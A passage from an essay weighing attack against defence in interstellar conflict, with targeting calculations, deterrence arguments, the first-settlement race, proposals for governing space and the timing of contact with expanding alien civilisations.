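It is less certain that war would be irrational. Millidge and Wiblin argue that the attacker would spend more than it could gain, but a civilisation that expects to last for billions of years could gain more than it spent even on a very long war. Suppose it spent its galaxy's entire output on the war for ten million years, and victory would give it a second galaxy's output for ten billion. Victory would bring in 1,000 times what it spent, so the war would be worth fighting even with a one in 500 chance of success.

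The threat of retaliation therefore deters an attacker more than the resources an attack would use. If the same attacker expected to lose half of its own galaxy, it would need a better than even chance of winning for the attack to be worthwhile. It would also gain less if the fighting ruined the territory it wanted, or if other civilisations saw the war and joined in. Wiblin thinks the war would be visible across the observable universe.

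Some attackers might not want territory. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg imagines a civilisation that cares only about preventing suffering. It might want to take resources away from a neighbour whose society caused some suffering, even if the neighbour's citizens were happy on average. Wiblin suggests that such an attacker could often get what it wanted by negotiating, using fewer resources than it would in a war. Millidge also makes an exception for young civilisations, which might be easy to destroy before they spread out.

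### Planets and neighbouring stars

At shorter distances, the attacker has much fresher information and needs a much smaller laser. The table uses the same beam and the same small change of speed as before:

| | Mars (20 light minutes) | Proxima Centauri (4.2 light years) | Andromeda (2.5 million light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the aiming information when the beam arrives | 40 minutes | 8.4 years | 5 million years |
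| Width of laser needed | 0.7 metres | 80 kilometres | 48 million kilometres |
| How far the target could have moved | 2.4 kilometres | 265,000 kilometres | 160 billion kilometres |
| Shots needed to cover that area | 1 | 780,000 | 280 quadrillion |
| Longest warning of a projectile at 0.9 of light speed | 2 minutes | 6 months | 280,000 years |

At 1,000 shots a second, an attacker at Proxima Centauri could cover the whole area in 13 minutes instead of nine million years. If the defender changed the habitat's speed by a kilometre per second, the attacker would need a million times as many shots, which would take about 25 years. Millidge accepts that attack and defence are more evenly balanced between neighbouring stars, although he still gives the defender a small advantage.

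Sandberg thinks the balance between attack and defence could change more than once as distances increase. Everything in Earth orbit is close together and very exposed to lasers, missiles and debris. Mars is safer for now, because a missile would take months to get there and its target could move. But once people can travel well between the stars, a single solar system will be small and accessible, and rival groups may find it hard to live side by side there. War might become difficult again at the scale of a galaxy, and the expansion of the universe keeps groups of galaxies apart permanently. He concludes that war looks unlikely "on some size scales but not on others".

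Crawford and Baxter (2015), in *The lethality of interplanetary warfare*, consider a colony in the solar system that fights for independence as the United States did. They argue that such a war would threaten the survival of the human species because societies able to travel between planets control so much energy. They want a political system that guarantees the colonies' freedom before anyone needs to fight for it.

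Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016) adds that the Earth's strong gravity makes it vulnerable to falling rocks. A rock that started almost at rest far away would hit the Earth at about 11 kilometres per second, with five times as much energy as if it had hit Mars. But the astrobiologist Charles Cockell points out that colonies would be vulnerable too, because a hole in one dome could kill thousands of people. He hopes that fear of mutual destruction would keep the peace.

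None of this directly contradicts Millidge, because a planet can be easy to destroy and hard to conquer. But it means the defender's advantage cannot protect people who live on planets. They would have to rely on deterrence, as nuclear powers do now, or on a common government, as the citizens of those powers do.

The essay *Colder Wars* argues that deterrence would probably fail between star systems because victims could not tell who had attacked them. An attacker could hide in the outer part of its enemy's solar system and push comets towards the inner planets, and the victim could trace the comets only to its own system. The attacker could also send a comet from one foreign system to another, which might then take revenge on the wrong party. The essay therefore predicts that each side would try to strike first.

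The essay also argues that blowing up an incoming object is pointless, since a billion tons of ice has the same mass in pieces. This is a good argument against shattering the object, but the defender could push it off course instead. A billion-ton object travelling at half the speed of light would miss its aiming point by about ten times the Earth's radius if it were pushed sideways at one metre per second when it was a light year away. To have time for this, the defender would have to notice it about three light years away. *Colder Wars* replies that the object could carry lasers to protect itself, and admits that it is unclear which side would then have the advantage.

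### Weapons nobody has invented

All these calculations rely on known physics. Faster-than-light travel, or a way to hide a projectile completely, could reverse the result, and people have often been wrong about which side new technology would favour. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill notes that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until someone found a way to overcome them.

Technological maturity would solve this problem, because no new weapons would be left to invent. But a civilisation would find it hard to know that it had reached maturity, and even harder to know that its neighbours had not advanced further, since any news from Andromeda is 2.5 million years old. A cautious civilisation might therefore keep looking for new weapons, and its neighbours might see this as preparation for an attack.

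However, future inventions could also help the defender, and some of the defender's advantages do not depend on any particular weapon. Whatever the attacker sends has to cross the distance, and anything slower than light can give warning. Removing these advantages would require a change in the basic laws of physics as we understand them, not just better weapons like the guns that defeated castles.

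### Why a peaceful future could begin with a race

If nobody can take a star system by force, the first owner can keep it indefinitely. MacAskill and Wiblin both conclude that how people first divide up space could determine who owns it forever. Wiblin expects a "cosmic land grab" lasting a few million years, followed by a stable patchwork.

MacAskill points out that under a "finders keepers" rule for dividing the stars, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins will get nearly all of them. If governments auction the stars, nearly all will go to the richest bidders. Officials could instead allocate them according to some principle, but if that principle is mistaken, the mistake might last as long as the settlements.

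The race could begin soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival.

In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) found that if two groups from the same species race to settle the universe and can see what each other is doing, the one with more resources can completely shut the other out. It also helps to settle nearby places at lower speeds first, then use their resources to send faster craft further away.

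If one group's craft travel at 98 per cent of the speed of light and another's at 99 per cent, the faster craft will cross a billion light years about ten million years sooner, ignoring the expansion of the universe, so they could leave millions of years later and still arrive first. On the way to Proxima Centauri, they would gain only 16 days. An early start therefore matters most for nearby resources, and whoever controls those can use them to reach everywhere else first.

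This makes the solar system the most important prize. One commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks the first group to start building collectors around the Sun would have a good chance of becoming dominant, unless AGI had already determined who would, and that this is probably only 10 to 35 years away. Another asks whether settling the solar system would give the leader a special advantage or just be another case of a large economy outgrowing the rest. Davidson's argument about the Sun's energy suggests that a leader who took only a proportional share would not pull further ahead.

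The prospect of a permanent peace could therefore make the period before it more dangerous. A country that expected to lose the race would know that it could never take anything back, so it might attack before its rival's spacecraft launched. Everyone would still be living on one planet then, where attacking is much easier than it would be between galaxies.

To avoid this, MacAskill suggests in another Forethought essay that people might delay widespread settlement and restrict attempts to seize resources in space. They could do this by treaty, or the United States and other leading countries could set a precedent. Crawford finds a parallel in the early United States, where Alexander Hamilton feared that the states would fight over the unsettled land to their west because they had no common judge. The federal government became that judge, although the states later fought a civil war. Crawford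 suggests reviving the United Nations Trusteeship Council, which no longer has any work, to act as the judge in space.

Any agreement on how to divide up space would have to come before the spacecraft left, because if a prepared star system is almost impossible to conquer, nobody can evict settlers who took more than their share. The parties could enforce the agreement by building it into the AI on every craft, but they would have to be sure nobody had secretly launched one without it.

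### When would we meet aliens?

Other civilisations may be in the same race. Sandberg favours Hanson's "grabby aliens" explanation, in which some civilisations expand quickly and change everything they reach, so no new intelligent species can arise in their territory. A young species like ours must therefore arise in a part of the universe that nobody has settled yet. If intelligence also takes many unlikely steps to evolve, we should expect to appear fairly late, not very long before the expanding civilisations meet and fill the remaining space.

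On this account, Sandberg thinks we might start to notice such aliens in about a billion years, which is close to Hanson's estimate of when we would have to compete with them. This is far from certain. Sandberg wonders why we do not belong to an enormous civilisation that exists after the aliens have met, if nearly everyone who ever lives will. He offers a possible answer but does not find it convincing.

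If contact with aliens is a billion years away, both sides will probably have reached technological maturity long before then. Neither could conquer the other, so the border might stay where their frontiers met. *Space races* notes that the prospect of alien competitors sets a distance scale for the race. Groups from Earth would have a reason to move faster, since the aliens would keep whatever they reached first, but even a thousand-year delay would make little difference to a border a billion light years away.

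The possibility of aliens also changes what we would lose by failing to settle space. MacAskill thinks that if all life on Earth died out, aliens would have about a 50 per cent chance of eventually settling our part of the universe. Our survival might therefore mainly affect who lives here rather than whether anyone does. As Wiblin says, that would be a gain only if our descendants were better than the average civilisation that might replace them.

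We would be much more vulnerable if mature aliens were already nearby. The Earth's orbit is predictable, and Millidge thinks a civilisation in another galaxy could destroy the planet without warning. Janne Korhonen, whom Nautilus describes as one of the few theorists of interstellar war, doubts that aliens would attack. They could get most raw materials more easily from asteroids and giant planets. They could not be certain of killing everyone, and a few survivors might learn from the attackers' technology and retaliate.

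Wiblin also takes comfort from the fact that nobody has destroyed us yet. If no attack has come in a billion years, the chance of an attack in the next 1,000 years is roughly one in a million. But this is weaker evidence than it appears, because we wouldn't be here if an attack had succeeded. We can also infer little from it about aliens who ignore simple life and attack only technological rivals, because our industry has been visible for only about 200 years. A laser fired in response could have reached us by now only from within about 100 light years.

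Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly place backups of its civilisation in random orbits around the solar system within 1,000 years. These backups would be less safe than habitats scattered across a galaxy, but an attacker in Andromeda could no longer end human civilisation by aiming at one planet.
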